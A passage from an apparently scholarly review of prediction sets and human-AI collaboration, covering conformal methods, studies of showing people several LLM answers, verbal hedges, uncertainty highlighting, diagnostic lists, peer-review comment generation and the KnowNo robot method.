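The set that gives this person the highest accuracy leaves out A, the most likely answer. The person rarely chooses A when it is correct but often chooses it when it is wrong, and never confuses B with C when A is removed. Coverage is a poor guide here because the most accurate set has lower coverage than two of the others.

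The same set would also cause a lot of harm. Alone, the person correctly identifies A in about 13% of all cases, and with the set they would get every one of these wrong. The 24 percentage points the set adds on B and C more than offset this loss, but it would be hard to defend to someone whose case was A.

De Toni and colleagues prove that finding the best set is NP-hard in general, meaning that no known method solves it efficiently in every case. They propose a shortcut. The algorithm takes the model's k highest-ranked labels, builds a set by repeatedly adding the label that gives the highest estimated accuracy, and does this for every k. It keeps the best set it finds. The estimate for a set S is

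Σ P(y) × C(y, y) / Σ C(y′, y),

where the outer sum runs over the labels y in S and the inner sum over the labels y′ in S. P(y) is the model's probability for y, and C(y′, y) is how often people working alone answer y′ when the truth is y. By this estimate, the result is never worse than a conformal set based on the same ranking.

They tested the algorithm with simulated people whose typical mistakes came from real answers to the distorted photographs.

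| Noise level | Person alone | Classifier alone | Best conformal sets | New sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 90.0% | 90.0% | 95.7% | 95.7% |
| 95 | 85.9% | 89.5% | 94.6% | 95.1% |
| 110 | 77.1% | 85.7% | 91.9% | 92.5% |
| 125 | 60.3% | 79.2% | 86.0% | 87.4% |

The simulated people did much better with either kind of set than they or the classifier did alone. The new sets improved on the best conformal result by at most 1.4 percentage points. The gain was larger on artificial data, up to about five points. In one such test, the new sets were larger on average but two to three times less likely to show the right label together with the label most often confused with it.

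These simulations gave the new method an advantage because the algorithm knew exactly how the simulated people chose. Real people may not follow the formula, and Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez's search, which doesn't use a formula, had already found better thresholds for real people than the formula did. The new method's small advantage over conformal sets might therefore disappear in practice.

### Asking the person first

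A system can also limit harm by asking for the person's own ideas before it shows a set. In the design described in the theory section, the person proposes a set and the system revises it, with separate limits on dropping right answers and on failing to add missing ones. Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues (2025) developed the version with a single exchange in *Human-AI Collaborative Uncertainty Quantification*.

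Calibration splits the examples by whether the person's set contained the right answer and computes an ordinary conformal threshold for each group. Each limit has its own guarantee if the new cases are exchangeable with the calibration data. If an expert's set misses the answer in 5% of 200 examples, only ten examples are left to calibrate the threshold that controls additions, so that threshold's actual performance could vary a lot.

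The next table shows the share of sets that contained the right answer and, in brackets, their average size.

| Task | Person's set | Model's set | Revised set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavily distorted photographs | 80% (2.0) | 91% (1.65) | 90% (1.49) |
| Diagnosis with GPT-4o | 87% (1.95) | 90% (9.12) | 93% (3.14) |
| Diagnosis with GPT-5 | 87% (1.95) | 93% (1.95) | 93% (1.65) |

Using the person's input made the sets smaller by about six diagnoses on average with GPT-4o, but by only 0.3 with GPT-5, a much stronger model. On the photographs, the targets were to keep the right answer 95% of the time when the person's set contained it and to add it 70% of the time when the set did not. The person's sets contained the right answer 80% of the time, so meeting these targets would give coverage of 0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.70 = 90%, which matches the result.

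No one proposed or used a set during these tests. For the photographs, the "person's" set was the two labels that earlier participants had chosen most often. For the diagnoses, it came from a rule-based program's list of likely conditions for artificial patients. The tests show that combining two sources can produce better sets, but they didn't measure whether people make better decisions with them.

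People may also change what they propose once they know how the system behaves, for example by listing more answers. The new cases would then no longer resemble the calibration data. A second version of the method therefore adjusts its thresholds after each case. When the person's set contained the right answer, the threshold b for keeping proposed answers changes to

b + η × (1 − ε) if the system dropped the answer, and b − η × ε if it kept it,

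where ε is the acceptable rate of dropped answers and η controls the size of each step. With ε = 5%, one error loosens the threshold as much as 19 successes tighten it, so the error rate settles near one in 20. This works however people behave, but it controls only the long-run average and allows clusters of errors along the way.

#### Conversations with several rounds

The 2026 design by Noorani and colleagues extends this to conversations in which the person and the system revise their sets in turn. Users define what counts as harm. They might count any round in which the system omits a right answer from the person's latest set, or only those in which the person has proposed it twice in a row. After T conversations, the share with a violation is at most

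ε + (1 + η) / (ηT).

With η = 0.1 and 1,000 conversations, this is 1.1 percentage points above the chosen limit. The limit applies to the share of all conversations, including those in which the person never had the right answer.

Noorani and colleagues tested this design on 50 people, who each counted shapes in cluttered images over 20 trials. In each trial, the person saw an image for one second and guessed a range of three consecutive numbers. An assistant based on Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had analysed a noisy copy of the image, then showed its own set. After a second look, lasting half a second, and a second exchange with the assistant, the person gave a final range and was free to ignore the assistant.

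The assistant's sets clearly influenced people's answers. In one version, people whose initial range included the right count dropped it in 5.1% of trials when the assistant's set included it, and in 35.3% when the set did not. In another version, people who started without the right count ended with it in 35.8% of trials when the assistant's set included it, and in 6.4% when the set did not. These people therefore still missed the right count in almost two thirds of the trials in which the assistant supplied it.

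These differences may partly reflect harder images, on which both the person and the assistant were more likely to make mistakes. Comparing the versions avoids this problem, because the researchers assigned people to them at random. People lost fewer right answers with a 5% limit on harm than with a 30% limit, and recovered more when the assistant had to supply missing answers more often. But each version had only about 17 people. Nobody worked without the assistant, so the experiment can't show whether the assistant made people more accurate overall.

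### What restriction would mean for generated text

The argument for restricting people to the set is much weaker for generated text than for labels. A reviewer of generated text can normally edit a draft, reject it or write a new one. If restricted to the set, the radiologist from the opening example would have to sign one of the three drafts, even after noticing that all of them were wrong.

With labels, the designer can always show the whole list, so the best setting can't do worse than the unaided person, apart from errors in estimating that setting. Drafts lack this protection because no set contains everything a reviewer could write. If radiologists write acceptable reports 85% of the time and only 70% of sets contain an acceptable draft, then in at least 15% of cases, requiring them to choose from the set prevents them from submitting an acceptable report they would have written themselves.

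Answering from outside the set is also less likely to cause an error with text than with labels. When only one label is right and the set contains it, any answer from outside the set is wrong, but a reviewer who rejects a good draft may still write an acceptable answer.

Suppose 90 of 100 sets contain an acceptable answer, and a reviewer who must choose from the set picks one in 81 cases. With free choice, the same reviewer rejects five of the ten bad sets and ten of the 90 good ones, including nine from which they would have picked a right answer. If the sets contain labels and the reviewer finds the right label in three of the five rejected bad cases, they lose nine right answers and gain three, so accuracy falls from 81% to 75%. If the sets contain drafts and the reviewer's own answers are acceptable 60% of the time, they succeed in six of the ten rejected good cases and three of the five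 rejected bad ones, so accuracy stays at 81%. A reviewer who writes better than this, or who can fix a draft by deleting one sentence, does better with free choice.

The monotonicity assumptions are doubtful for text too. An extra wrong label can only distract, but a reviewer who sees an extra wrong draft may notice that it conflicts with the others and check the source. An extra draft may also be acceptable, which makes it easier to choose well. If larger sets sometimes help, we can no longer infer from a person's answer with one set how they would have done with others, and the simple formula for harm can miss cases.

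Asking the reviewer first seems a better fit, since it leaves them free to write. Noorani and colleagues caution that prediction sets may be the wrong way to express uncertainty when answers are open-ended. One workaround is to apply the method to a fixed list of facts instead of whole texts. Before anyone drafted the report, a radiologist could mark the findings they see on a standard list, and the system could suggest any they had missed. The guarantees would then cover the list of findings, but someone would still have to check that the report described them correctly.

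## Experiments with several answers written by language models

Several experiments have given people two or more texts from a language model at once. The researchers chose the number of texts in advance, so a set's size gave no information about the model's confidence. Nobody had calibrated how often a set would contain an admissible answer, so none of the sets had a coverage guarantee. Any benefit had to come from the texts themselves, either because one was better than the model's first answer or because a disagreement between them prompted the reader to look more closely.

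### Passages that disagree

In *One vs. Many*, Lee, Son and colleagues (2024) asked 252 people to read one, two or three passages answering the question "Which country in Europe has the most Nobel Laureates in science?" In a pilot, only about 20% of people correctly answered the United Kingdom. The researchers took two passages from ChatGPT, one with the right answer and one naming Germany, edited them to have matching details, and made paraphrases of each. They assigned 18 people to each of 14 groups, which covered every mix and order of right and wrong passages.

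The researchers chose to test conflicting main answers after comparing 60 pairs of ChatGPT responses. They found five kinds of differences, ranging from different main answers to different wording for the same content, which was the most common. Someone comparing real samples would therefore have to look past many harmless differences to find one that matters.

People who read conflicting passages rated the AI's abilities an estimated 0.16 standard deviations lower. One wrote, "You can't trust it to give you a real answer." Others noticed the conflict but still found the reasoning sound.

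The effect on comprehension is harder to interpret. Participants answered three questions about the content, and their average scores were similar whether the passages agreed or not. A regression that adjusted for other features of the passages estimated that disagreement raised scores by 0.13 standard deviations. The estimate was 0.11 and statistically significant with two passages, but there was no significant effect with three.

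The simple averages may be a better guide than the regression. The researchers assigned people at random, and half of the passages were right on average in both the consistent and the conflicting groups, so the comparison is fairly even, although people in the conflicting groups had more to read. The regression is meant to separate the effect of disagreement from the effect of the share of right passages. But the passages disagreed exactly when some were right and others wrong, so the share alone determines whether there was a disagreement, and the estimate depends on how the regression models the effect of the share. Scores also rose with the share of right passages, which suggests that they partly measured whether people had received correct information.

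Participants had also answered the main question before reading anything. The next table shows how many of those whose first answer differed from the one in most passages switched to the majority's answer.

| What they read | First answer wrong, most passages right | First answer right, most passages wrong |
|---|---|---|
| One passage, or several that agreed | 36 of 38 (95%) | 18 of 19 (95%) |
| Three passages, one of which disagreed | 27 of 38 (71%) | 11 of 16 (69%) |

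Disagreement made people less willing to follow the majority, but by about the same amount whether the majority was right or wrong. It therefore didn't make them better at telling right answers from wrong ones, although the numbers are small. Extra passages gave little protection when they all repeated the same error. In the first row, 15 of the 16 people who started with the right answer gave it up after reading two or three wrong passages.

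#### Would two answers help with a more accurate model?

Lee and colleagues also resampled their participants to imitate models that give the right answer between 50% and 98% of the time. People who read a single passage had the highest opinion of the AI at every level of accuracy. Two passages improved comprehension at every level, and the benefit grew as the model became more accurate. Three passages reduced comprehension, but this effect disappeared near 100% accuracy. The researchers suggest that people with three passages followed the majority and skimmed because there was more to read.

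Resampling adds no new people, so these results are less certain than they look. If a model is right 98% of the time and its errors are independent, 96% of its pairs contain two right passages and 4% contain a disagreement. At that accuracy, the comparison is mostly between the 18 people who read two right passages and the 18 who read one. Disagreement therefore can't explain much of the benefit, but reading the same facts twice might.

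Lee and colleagues recommend showing two answers when a model is less accurate and one when its accuracy is above 90%, because above that level a second answer adds an unnecessary risk of teaching people something false. The advice is sensible, but it doesn't follow from their simulation, in which two passages helped more as accuracy rose. All of their results also come from a single question.

### When agreement misleads

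People who see several answers tend to treat agreement as evidence. Swoopes, Holloway and Glassman (2025), in *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity on Trust*, studied this with 19 people from one university, mostly graduate students. Each person considered one question in three conditions: with one GPT-4 answer, with ten answers, and with ten answers in which matching parts had the same colour. The display had no significant effect on questionnaire ratings of workload, trust or how human the system seemed. With so few people, the study could have missed a moderate effect, and these ratings don't measure whether anyone answered better.

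In the interviews, participants described checking the answers against one another, and several took agreement as a sign of accuracy. One said that if the main answer was always the same, "I wouldn't even check Google." Another inferred from ten matching answers that the model might be using a reliable source. Disagreement between answers lowered some people's trust, as Lee and colleagues also found, but one participant thought varied answers showed how much the model knew.

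Swoopes and colleagues ask what happens if the model produces the wrong answer more often than the right one. One of their own questions, for example, is a puzzle about which of three unrelated women has an elder brother. Olive has a sister, while Keira and Clarissa have brothers. Keira was the first child in her family, and the others were the last in theirs. Only Clarissa can have an elder brother, but eight of the ten GPT-4 answers began by naming Keira, so anyone who followed the majority of the opening sentences would have been wrong. Current models should solve this puzzle easily, but on harder questions they can also give the wrong answer more often than the right one.

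Agreement is strong evidence only if the errors are independent, and samples from one model share the same training and the same misconceptions. Suppose a model answers yes-or-no questions. On 80% of them, each sample has a 95% chance of being right. On the other 20%, the model has learned a misconception, and each sample has only a 10% chance. A single answer is then right 78% of the time. When three samples agree, the chance that they are right is

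(0.8 × 0.95³ + 0.2 × 0.10³) / (0.8 × 0.95³ + 0.2 × 0.10³ + 0.8 × 0.05³ + 0.2 × 0.90³) ≈ 82%.

If each answer had a 78% chance of being right, independently of the others, three matching answers would be right 98% of the time. In the example, the second and third answers add only about four percentage points. Even ten matching answers would be right only 87% of the time, because the model repeats the misconceptions when it is sampled again.

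A team can detect this problem with calibration data. It could take questions with known answers, find those on which all the samples agree, and measure how often the shared answer is right. In the example, the result would be 82%, not 98%. Singletons need the same check, because a system that groups answers by meaning turns ten matching answers into a set of one.

### Several suggestions for the next phrase of an email

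In other experiments, people used the model's suggestions in their own writing. *The Impact of Multiple Parallel Phrase Suggestions on Email Input and Composition* (Buschek, Zürn and Eiband, 2021) compared several suggestions with one. Each of the 156 participants wrote four short emails, such as birthday wishes to a manager. A version of GPT-2 offered no suggestions for one email, and one, three or six at a time for the others. Each suggestion was up to four words long, and participants could accept one or keep typing.

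| | None | One | Three | Six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lists from which the writer accepted a phrase | – | 10% | 15% | 19% |
| Accepted phrases that the writer then changed | – | 26% | 20% | 18% |
| Suggested words in the finished email | – | 14.7 | 21.5 | 19.7 |
| Seconds to choose a phrase | – | 2.4 | 4.0 | 5.5 |
| Seconds to write the email | 196 | 188 | 209 | 247 |

With more suggestions, writers found a usable phrase more often and changed it less. They also took longer, but the difference was significant only between six suggestions and one or none. Emails written with six suggestions took 38 seconds longer on average than those written with three, and contained slightly fewer suggested words. In a questionnaire, 62% of participants called three suggestions "just right", against 44% for six and 34% for one.

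Extra suggestions raised acceptance more among non-native English speakers than among native speakers. Non-native speakers may have known what they wanted to say but not the usual phrase for it, which a list could supply. This fits the argument in the theory section that sets help most when they add to what a person already knows.

Writers chose the first phrase most often. In lists of six, they accepted the first phrase 5.8% of the time and each of the last two 1.6% of the time. The system listed phrases from most to least probable, so writers may have favored the first phrase because it was better, because they tended to read from the top, or both.

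Buschek and colleagues measured what writers accepted, but no one judged whether the emails were better. The suggestions also affected wording. In the birthday emails, phrases such as "have a lovely day" were 14 times as common when people wrote without suggestions. Writers can quickly tell whether a four-word phrase matches what they want to say, and each extra phrase took them about a second. When a reviewer compares three medical reports, each extra report takes much longer because the reviewer has to check facts.

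### Lists of possible diagnoses

Doctors often work with a differential diagnosis, a list of conditions that could explain a patient's symptoms. A language model can write one too, and the right diagnosis is often on the list but not at the top. *Conditional Perplexity Scoring for Large Language Model−Generated Differential Diagnoses in Case Reports* gives results for 392 published cases. GPT-4's first diagnosis was right in 54.6% of them, and its list of about ten included the right one in 86.7%. LLaMA2's figures were 23.0% and 54.6%. To match the accuracy of GPT-4's first answer, a doctor choosing from its lists would need to pick correctly in 63% of the cases where the list included the right diagnosis (54.6/86.7), and about nine of the ten diagnoses on a typical list are wrong. The study had no human users, so it can't show whether doctors would reach that rate.

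McDuff, Schaekermann and colleagues (2025), in *Towards accurate differential diagnosis with large language models*, tested a model's lists of diagnoses with 20 experienced clinicians and 302 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Two clinicians read each case, and each listed three to ten diagnoses without help. Both then revised their lists using internet search and other standard resources. One of them, chosen at random, could also use AMIE, a medical language model from Google, and usually began by asking it for the ten most likely diagnoses.

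The next table shows how often the right diagnosis came first and how often it was anywhere on the list. The last column is the first figure divided by the second.

| | Right diagnosis first | Right diagnosis on the list | First, when on the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians without help | 15.9% | 33.6% | 47% |
| Clinicians with search | 24.3% | 44.5% | 55% |
| Clinicians with the model | 25.2% | 51.8% | 49% |
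| Model alone | 29.2% | 59.1% | 49% |

Clinicians included the right diagnosis in their lists more often with the model than with search, a statistically significant difference, but they put it first about as often. In the terms of the theory section, coverage rose, but the chance of picking correctly from a list that contained the right diagnosis fell by nearly enough to cancel the gain. Higher coverage is still useful to a doctor, who can order tests for several conditions on a list, but it is less useful to a reviewer who must settle on one answer.

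Part of the gain may have come from longer lists, which are more likely to include the right diagnosis. Lists averaged 7.6 diagnoses with the model and 6.9 with search. But specialists who read the full cases also rated the lists written with the model as more appropriate, so the clinicians weren't simply adding poor guesses.

The model rarely led clinicians to drop a right diagnosis. With its help, they added the right one in 73 cases and dropped it in 11, compared with 37 and 12 with search. Revising the lists took just over seven minutes in both groups. The diagnosis results are more encouraging than those on labels, where people shown a wrong suggestion often adopted it, possibly because the clinicians had already written down their own diagnoses and could add to the list without removing anything.

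Clinicians using the model still did worse than the model alone, even though they had images and tables that the model didn't. McDuff and colleagues interviewed the clinicians and suggest three reasons: the clinicians stayed close to their first lists, their follow-up questions sometimes led the model towards wrong conclusions, and the model's uncertainty wasn't clear from its answers. The first reason is a drawback of asking people for their own ideas before showing them a set, though doing so otherwise seems a good way to protect right answers.

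The trial doesn't show whether a list is better than a single answer, because no clinician saw only the model's top diagnosis. The group with the model got its medical knowledge, its alternatives and a chance to ask questions together, and any of these could explain the benefit. The cases were also puzzles with enough clues for a specialist to solve them, and McDuff and colleagues caution that the results may not apply to everyday patients.

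A newer study, *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases*, examines how language models affect physicians' accuracy on rare diseases. It can't fill this gap because its main result counts only the primary diagnosis, which had to match the reference exactly. The researchers didn't score the quality of the lists, and they acknowledge that this overlooks the value of a good list whose first entry is wrong. Their main measure corresponds to the first column of the table above, where the model made the least difference.

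### Verbal hedges

A system can also express doubt without offering alternatives, for example by starting an answer with "I'm not sure, but". Kim, Liao and colleagues, in *I'm Not Sure, But* (2024), tested such hedges on 404 people who answered eight yes-or-no medical questions. The AI answered four of the questions correctly and four incorrectly. One group saw no hedges. Two groups saw hedges on half of the AI's answers, one in the first person and the other in more general wording ("It's not clear, but"). A fourth group had no AI. Everyone could search the internet.

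Participants answered 63.9% of the questions correctly when the AI's answers were unhedged and 72.8% when some of them had first-person hedges. With general hedges, they answered 67.9% correctly, which was not significantly better than with no hedges. People without the AI did best, at 74.2%, but the AI was wrong half the time.

The table separates the questions the AI got right from those it got wrong, and shows how often people gave the right answer.

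| What people saw | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 77.9% | 64.7% |
| AI that never hedged | 88.5% | 33.0% |
| AI with first-person hedges: answer without a hedge | 92.2% | 43.6% |
| AI with first-person hedges: answer with a hedge | 89.2% | 52.0% |
| AI with general hedges: answer without a hedge | 94.8% | 32.8% |
| AI with general hedges: answer with a hedge | 83.1% | 48.0% |

The researchers placed the hedges at random, so a hedge gave no information about whether an answer was right. Hedges still helped because they made people more cautious, which is useful when half of the answers are wrong. With a better model, the same hedges could lower people's accuracy. A first-person hedge raised accuracy by 8.4 percentage points when the model's answer was wrong and lowered it by 3.0 points when the answer was right. If these effects stayed the same, random first-person hedges would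 help only when more than 26% of the model's answers were wrong (3.0/11.4). For general hedges, the threshold would be about 43%.

Hedges that appeared mainly on wrong answers could help even if errors were much rarer. The system would have to estimate its own reliability to place them, so such hedges need calibration as much as prediction sets do. Even then, a hedge only warns readers and doesn't give them another answer. In this experiment, people had to find one by searching or reading the linked sources.

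### Highlighting doubtful text

Highlighting can show which part of an answer is doubtful. In *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making*, Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2025) asked 120 people to choose between pairs of cars with a language model's help. The better car had more cargo space for its length. One group saw plain answers. A second group saw measurements highlighted in red if the model had given them a probability of 50% or less, and in green otherwise. A third group saw only the red highlights.

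On two easy comparisons, all three groups did well. On a third, where the model tended to give a wrong measurement with low confidence, 26% of people who saw plain answers chose the right car, compared with 58% of those who saw both colours and 53% of those who saw only red. People's ratings of the tool's reliability did not change significantly.

The highlights helped by prompting people to ask follow-up questions. Among participants with highlights who began by asking for a full comparison, 5 of 24 made a useful follow-up query on the second easy task and 15 of 31 on the hard one. Among participants with plain answers who began the same way, only 2 of 19 followed up on either task.

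The experiment made checking unusually effective. The researchers had supplied the model with the correct measurements for every query except the first one on the hard task, so a second query was likely to correct the error. In ordinary use, a model that has learned a wrong measurement may repeat it. The researchers had also chosen an error on which the model's confidence was low. Highlights based on the model's probabilities won't mark an error that the model makes with high confidence, and repeated samples are likely to contain the same error.

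A highlight and a second answer can both draw attention to the same error. A highlight marks the doubtful measurement in the text the person is already reading. A second answer may supply the right measurement, but the reader has to find the difference and decide which version to believe. Spatharioti and colleagues didn't test a second answer, and Lee and colleagues didn't test highlighting, although they suggest marking the differences between outputs. Swoopes and colleagues marked the similarities instead and found no significant effect on workload.

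### Contradictions inside one answer

When two coherent answers disagree, the reader knows that at least one is wrong but needs other knowledge to decide which. If a single answer contradicts itself, the reader can see that something is wrong without a second answer. In the puzzle about Keira, for example, one GPT-4 answer said that she had an elder brother and then explained that any brother of hers must be younger.

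Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) measured how people react to explanations that contradict themselves in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*. They gave 308 people difficult factual questions with answers from a fictional system called Theta. The answers came with an explanation, links to sources, both or neither. Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One put Brazil's population at 213 million and South America's at 430 million, but also included the claim that more than two thirds of the continent's people live in Brazil.

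People agreed with the wrong answer about 73% of the time when it had no explanation, 83.3% when its explanation was consistent, and 69.7% when its explanation contradicted itself. A contradiction roughly cancelled the persuasive effect of an explanation, but people still usually accepted the wrong answer. The Brazil example contained the numbers needed to correct it, since 213 million is only about half of 430 million.

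The contradictions arose naturally rather than through random assignment, and they appeared in only three questions, so some of the difference could come from those questions being easier to doubt. None of the explanations for right answers contradicted themselves, so the experiment can't show whether a contradiction in a minor detail would make people reject a right answer. That could easily happen with long reports, where one wrong sentence may appear among many good ones.

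An earlier study by the same researchers, with 16 people using ChatGPT, included both kinds of inconsistency. One participant saw the model give 2008 and then 2006 as the year of Tesla's first car, asked three more questions to check individual facts, and reached the right answer. Disagreement is useful in a conversation like this because the person can investigate it. In the experiment by Lee and colleagues, people saw a fixed set of passages and couldn't search for more information, which may be one reason disagreement didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones.

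Neither kind of inconsistency helps people notice an error that the model makes coherently and repeatedly. Nine of Theta's 12 wrong explanations contained no contradiction. To catch errors like these, readers need evidence from outside the model, such as the sources that Theta sometimes provided. Adding links to answers without explanations reduced agreement with wrong answers from 78.2% to 68.2% and raised agreement with right ones from 67.2% to 73.4%. Disagreement between passages, by contrast, had made people less likely to follow the majority, whether it was right or wrong. But people opened a source in only about a quarter of the cases where they had one, and 189 of the 308 never opened any.

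## Studies that combine generated answers, calibration and human choice

In the studies in the previous section, people chose among uncalibrated texts, while researchers have mostly used automatic tests to evaluate calibrated sets, such as those from conformal language modeling. Lu, Qu and Gurevych (2026), in *Judgment-Grounded Expansion for Peer Review Generation*, came close to combining calibration with human choice. They recorded which of several generated comments people chose, then used those choices as calibration data.

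Their system helps with peer review. The reviewer reads a paper and types a judgment, such as "The novelty of this paper is good." A language model, GPT-OSS-120B, identifies two to five angles the judgment might imply and writes a comment for each, with evidence from the paper. The comments therefore differ in substance, not only in wording. The reviewer can accept a comment, ask for changes or reject them all.

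The reviewer has to take a position before the model writes anything, so a fluent draft is less likely to replace the reviewer's own view. This also changes what counts as a right answer, because the model's output has to match what the reviewer meant, which only the reviewer knows.

### What six reviewers did with the comments

Six PhD students with reviewing experience used the system to review 14 draft papers on topics they knew. They typed 81 judgments, averaging 17.5 words each.

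| Outcome | Judgments | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted a comment at once | 59 | 72.8% |
| Accepted a comment after changes | 9 | 11.1% |
| Rejected all comments | 13 | 16.1% |

Many of the rejections resulted from what the participants had typed. A third of the rejected cases began with a very short or generic judgment, and a quarter began with a hedge or a question. The system worked best for reviewers who had already made up their minds, so the study provides little evidence about whether alternatives help someone who is unsure.

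Accepted comments could still need correction before they were ready to send. On a seven-point scale, participants rated the effort of correcting the generated reviews at 4.15, close to the middle. They still preferred the system to writing from scratch (5.92) and were fairly satisfied with their final reviews (5.69). They found having several candidates helpful but said it added to the mental effort. Some wanted to combine parts of different comments, which the interface didn't allow.

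Lu and colleagues also tested the approach without people. They used simulated judgments and had a language model compare the resulting reviews with fully automatic ones. The automatic reviews did better at first, winning on technical accuracy in 51% of comparisons and losing in 42%. After automated checks replaced some of the comments with revised versions, the figures reversed. Information about the reviewer's position was apparently not enough without a round of checking and revision. These comparisons used one comment per judgment, so they don't show what alternatives add.

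### Predicting which comment a reviewer will choose

Participants accepted a comment in 68 cases, for which the model had generated an average of 3.93 candidates. Lu and colleagues used these cases to check whether a system could have shown fewer candidates. They ranked the candidates by several scores, including the probability the model assigned to the whole comment and the comment's similarity to what the reviewer had typed. The table shows how often the chosen comment was among those ranked highest.

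| Ranking | First | Top two | Top three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 26.2% | 52.5% | 78.6% |
| Probability of the comment | 42.6% | 64.7% | 82.4% |
| Similarity to the judgment | 35.3% | 66.2% | 85.3% |
| Both scores combined | 41.2% | 64.7% | 86.8% |

The best single score ranked the chosen comment first in 29 of the 68 cases, about 11 more than a random order would. This gap is unlikely to be due to chance, though the choices came from only six people. The differences between the scores mean little, because a single choice changes a score's result by 1.5 percentage points.

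No participant saw just one comment, but these figures put rough limits on how much the alternatives could have helped. If the system had shown only the most probable comment, participants would presumably have accepted it in the 29 of 81 judgments (36%) where they chose it anyway. If they had also settled for it whenever they preferred another candidate, acceptance would have been 84%, the same as with the full set. The alternatives therefore raised acceptance by between 0 and 48 percentage points. Narrowing that range would require a comparison group shown only single comments.

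### Calibrating sets to people's choices

To build conformal sets, Lu and colleagues split the 68 choices into two halves. They used the chosen comments in one half to set a threshold and the other half to measure coverage, here the share of cases in which the set contains the comment the reviewer chose. They tried target coverage levels from 50% to 90% and averaged the results over five splits.

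Lu and colleagues used either each candidate's raw score or its rank among the candidates for the same judgment. Ranks generally gave higher coverage for sets of the same size. However, calibrating a threshold on ranks amounts to choosing a number k. Every set then contains the top k candidates, or all of them if the model wrote fewer. They recommend conformal prediction partly because it adapts the set size to each case, but the rank version, which worked best, loses most of that advantage.

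The ranking results also show roughly how many comments a reviewer would have to read. The next table applies the calibration formula to the combined score, assuming that 34 calibration choices have about the same mix of ranks as all 68.

| Target coverage | Choice that sets the threshold | Candidates kept | Chosen comments among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 32nd of 34 | top four | at least 87% |
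| 80% | 28th of 34 | top three | 87% |
| 70% | 25th of 34 | top three | 87% |
| 60% | 21st of 34 | top two | 65% |
| 50% | 18th of 34 | top two | 65% |

At a target of 90%, the system would remove a comment only when the model had written five. Cutting the set to two comments would mean leaving out the comment the reviewer would choose about a third of the time. Because there are so few candidates and the scores are so weak, calibration saves reviewers little reading.

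Coverage would also be lower in use than these figures, because Lu and colleagues calibrated only on the 68 judgments in which the participant accepted a candidate comment. In the other 13, the participant found no candidate good enough. Sets with 90% coverage of those 68 judgments would contain an acceptable comment for only about 76% of all 81 (0.9 × 68/81).

Participants chose from all the candidates and never saw the conformal sets. Someone who sees two comments might choose differently from someone who sees four, or might reject both. The sets might reduce mental effort, as Lu and colleagues hope, but nobody has measured that for this system.

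#### Preference and correctness

Calibrating on people's choices relies on their judgment instead of the automatic tests of admissibility that passed an X-ray report naming the wrong lung. A reviewer may choose a comment because it supports their opinion, even if it misdescribes the paper, and the calibration would count that comment as the right answer. Participants were supposed to check the evidence in each comment, but no one checked afterwards whether the accepted comments were accurate.

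People also differ in what they accept. In a separate check, two graduate students compared generated comments with comments from human reviewers. In 72% of 82 cases, they agreed on whether the generated comment made the intended point, and in 63% of 59 cases, they agreed on whether it was specific enough. A threshold that suits one reviewer may therefore not suit another. The random splits put choices by the same six people in both halves, so the measured coverage doesn't show how the sets would perform for other people.

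### A robot that asks for help

A set can also determine whether a system involves a person at all. Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, designed a method called KnowNo for robots that follow spoken or written instructions. In their example, someone tells a robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave when there are two bowls on the counter, one plastic and one metal. The robot decides what to do as follows:

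1. A language model writes four possible actions that differ in meaning, and the system adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here".
2. The model treats the five options as a multiple-choice question. The probability it gives to each letter becomes that option's score.
3. Conformal prediction keeps the options whose probability is above a calibrated threshold.
4. If one action remains, the robot carries it out. If several options remain, the robot asks a person to choose.

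The multiple-choice step lets the method compare actions whose descriptions differ in length, since longer texts otherwise tend to get lower probabilities. The fifth option, "an option not listed here", is right when all four actions are wrong, so there is always a right option for the set to include. This removes the limit on coverage that affects other sets of generated text. A person who picks the fifth option tells the robot what to do instead. A set of draft reports could include a similar option, and calibration would then determine when to offer it.

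#### The guarantee and its condition

With ε as the tolerated failure rate and δ as the chance of unlucky calibration data, the guarantee is

P( P(the task succeeds | calibration data) ≥ 1 − ε ) ≥ 1 − δ.

Ren and colleagues used 400 calibration scenarios and a δ of 0.01. They assume that the person always picks the right option when the set contains it (a = 1 in the theory section), so accuracy equals coverage and the guarantee follows from ordinary coverage. They also assume that the robot can physically carry out the chosen action.

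If each step of a three-step task independently had 95% coverage, all three sets would contain the right action only 86% of the time. KnowNo therefore calibrates on whole sequences and scores each one by the lowest probability the model gives to the right action at any step. If those probabilities are 0.9, 0.4 and 0.8, the sequence scores 0.4. KnowNo then sets a threshold that enough sequences meet to reach the target coverage, and applies it at every step.

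When several actions would be acceptable at a step, the guarantee applies to the acceptable action that the model ranks highest. Ren and colleagues therefore showed the options in ranked order and asked the person to take the first acceptable one. This rule restricts how people choose, and a reviewer who preferred a lower-ranked draft would break it.

#### How much help the robot needed

The researchers tested KnowNo in simulation and on real robots, mostly with PaLM-2L, a Google language model from 2023. They mainly compared KnowNo with an uncalibrated method that adds options in order of probability until their combined probability passes a set level. For the two tests in the table, they adjusted that level so that both methods planned equally well.

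| Test | Method | Right plan | Average set size | Asked for help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting toy food | KnowNo | 76% | 1.72 | 58% of steps |
| | Uncalibrated sets | 76% | 2.04 | 72% of steps |
| | Never asks | 41% | – | 0% |
| Handling objects in a kitchen | KnowNo | 87% | 2.22 | 67% of trials |
| | Uncalibrated sets | 87% | 2.38 | 81% of trials |
| | Never asks | 62% | – | 0% |

Across all the tests, KnowNo cut requests for help by 10–24%, with the largest reductions on the most ambiguous instructions. In the food-sorting test, the robot still needed help at least once in 92% of trials.

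With GPT-3.5, a weaker model, KnowNo asked for help more often, in 86% of cases, but it did not fail more often and still met its target of 85%. GPT-3.5 favored the last two letters in the multiple-choice question, whatever they stood for.

Ren and colleagues obtained these results by assuming that people never choose wrongly, which they name as a limitation. In every 100 trials of the kitchen test, the robot would act alone in 33 and have the right plan in 87, so at least 54 of the right plans would depend on a person's answer. If people got one in ten of those answers wrong, the success rate would fall to about 82% or lower, below the 85% target.

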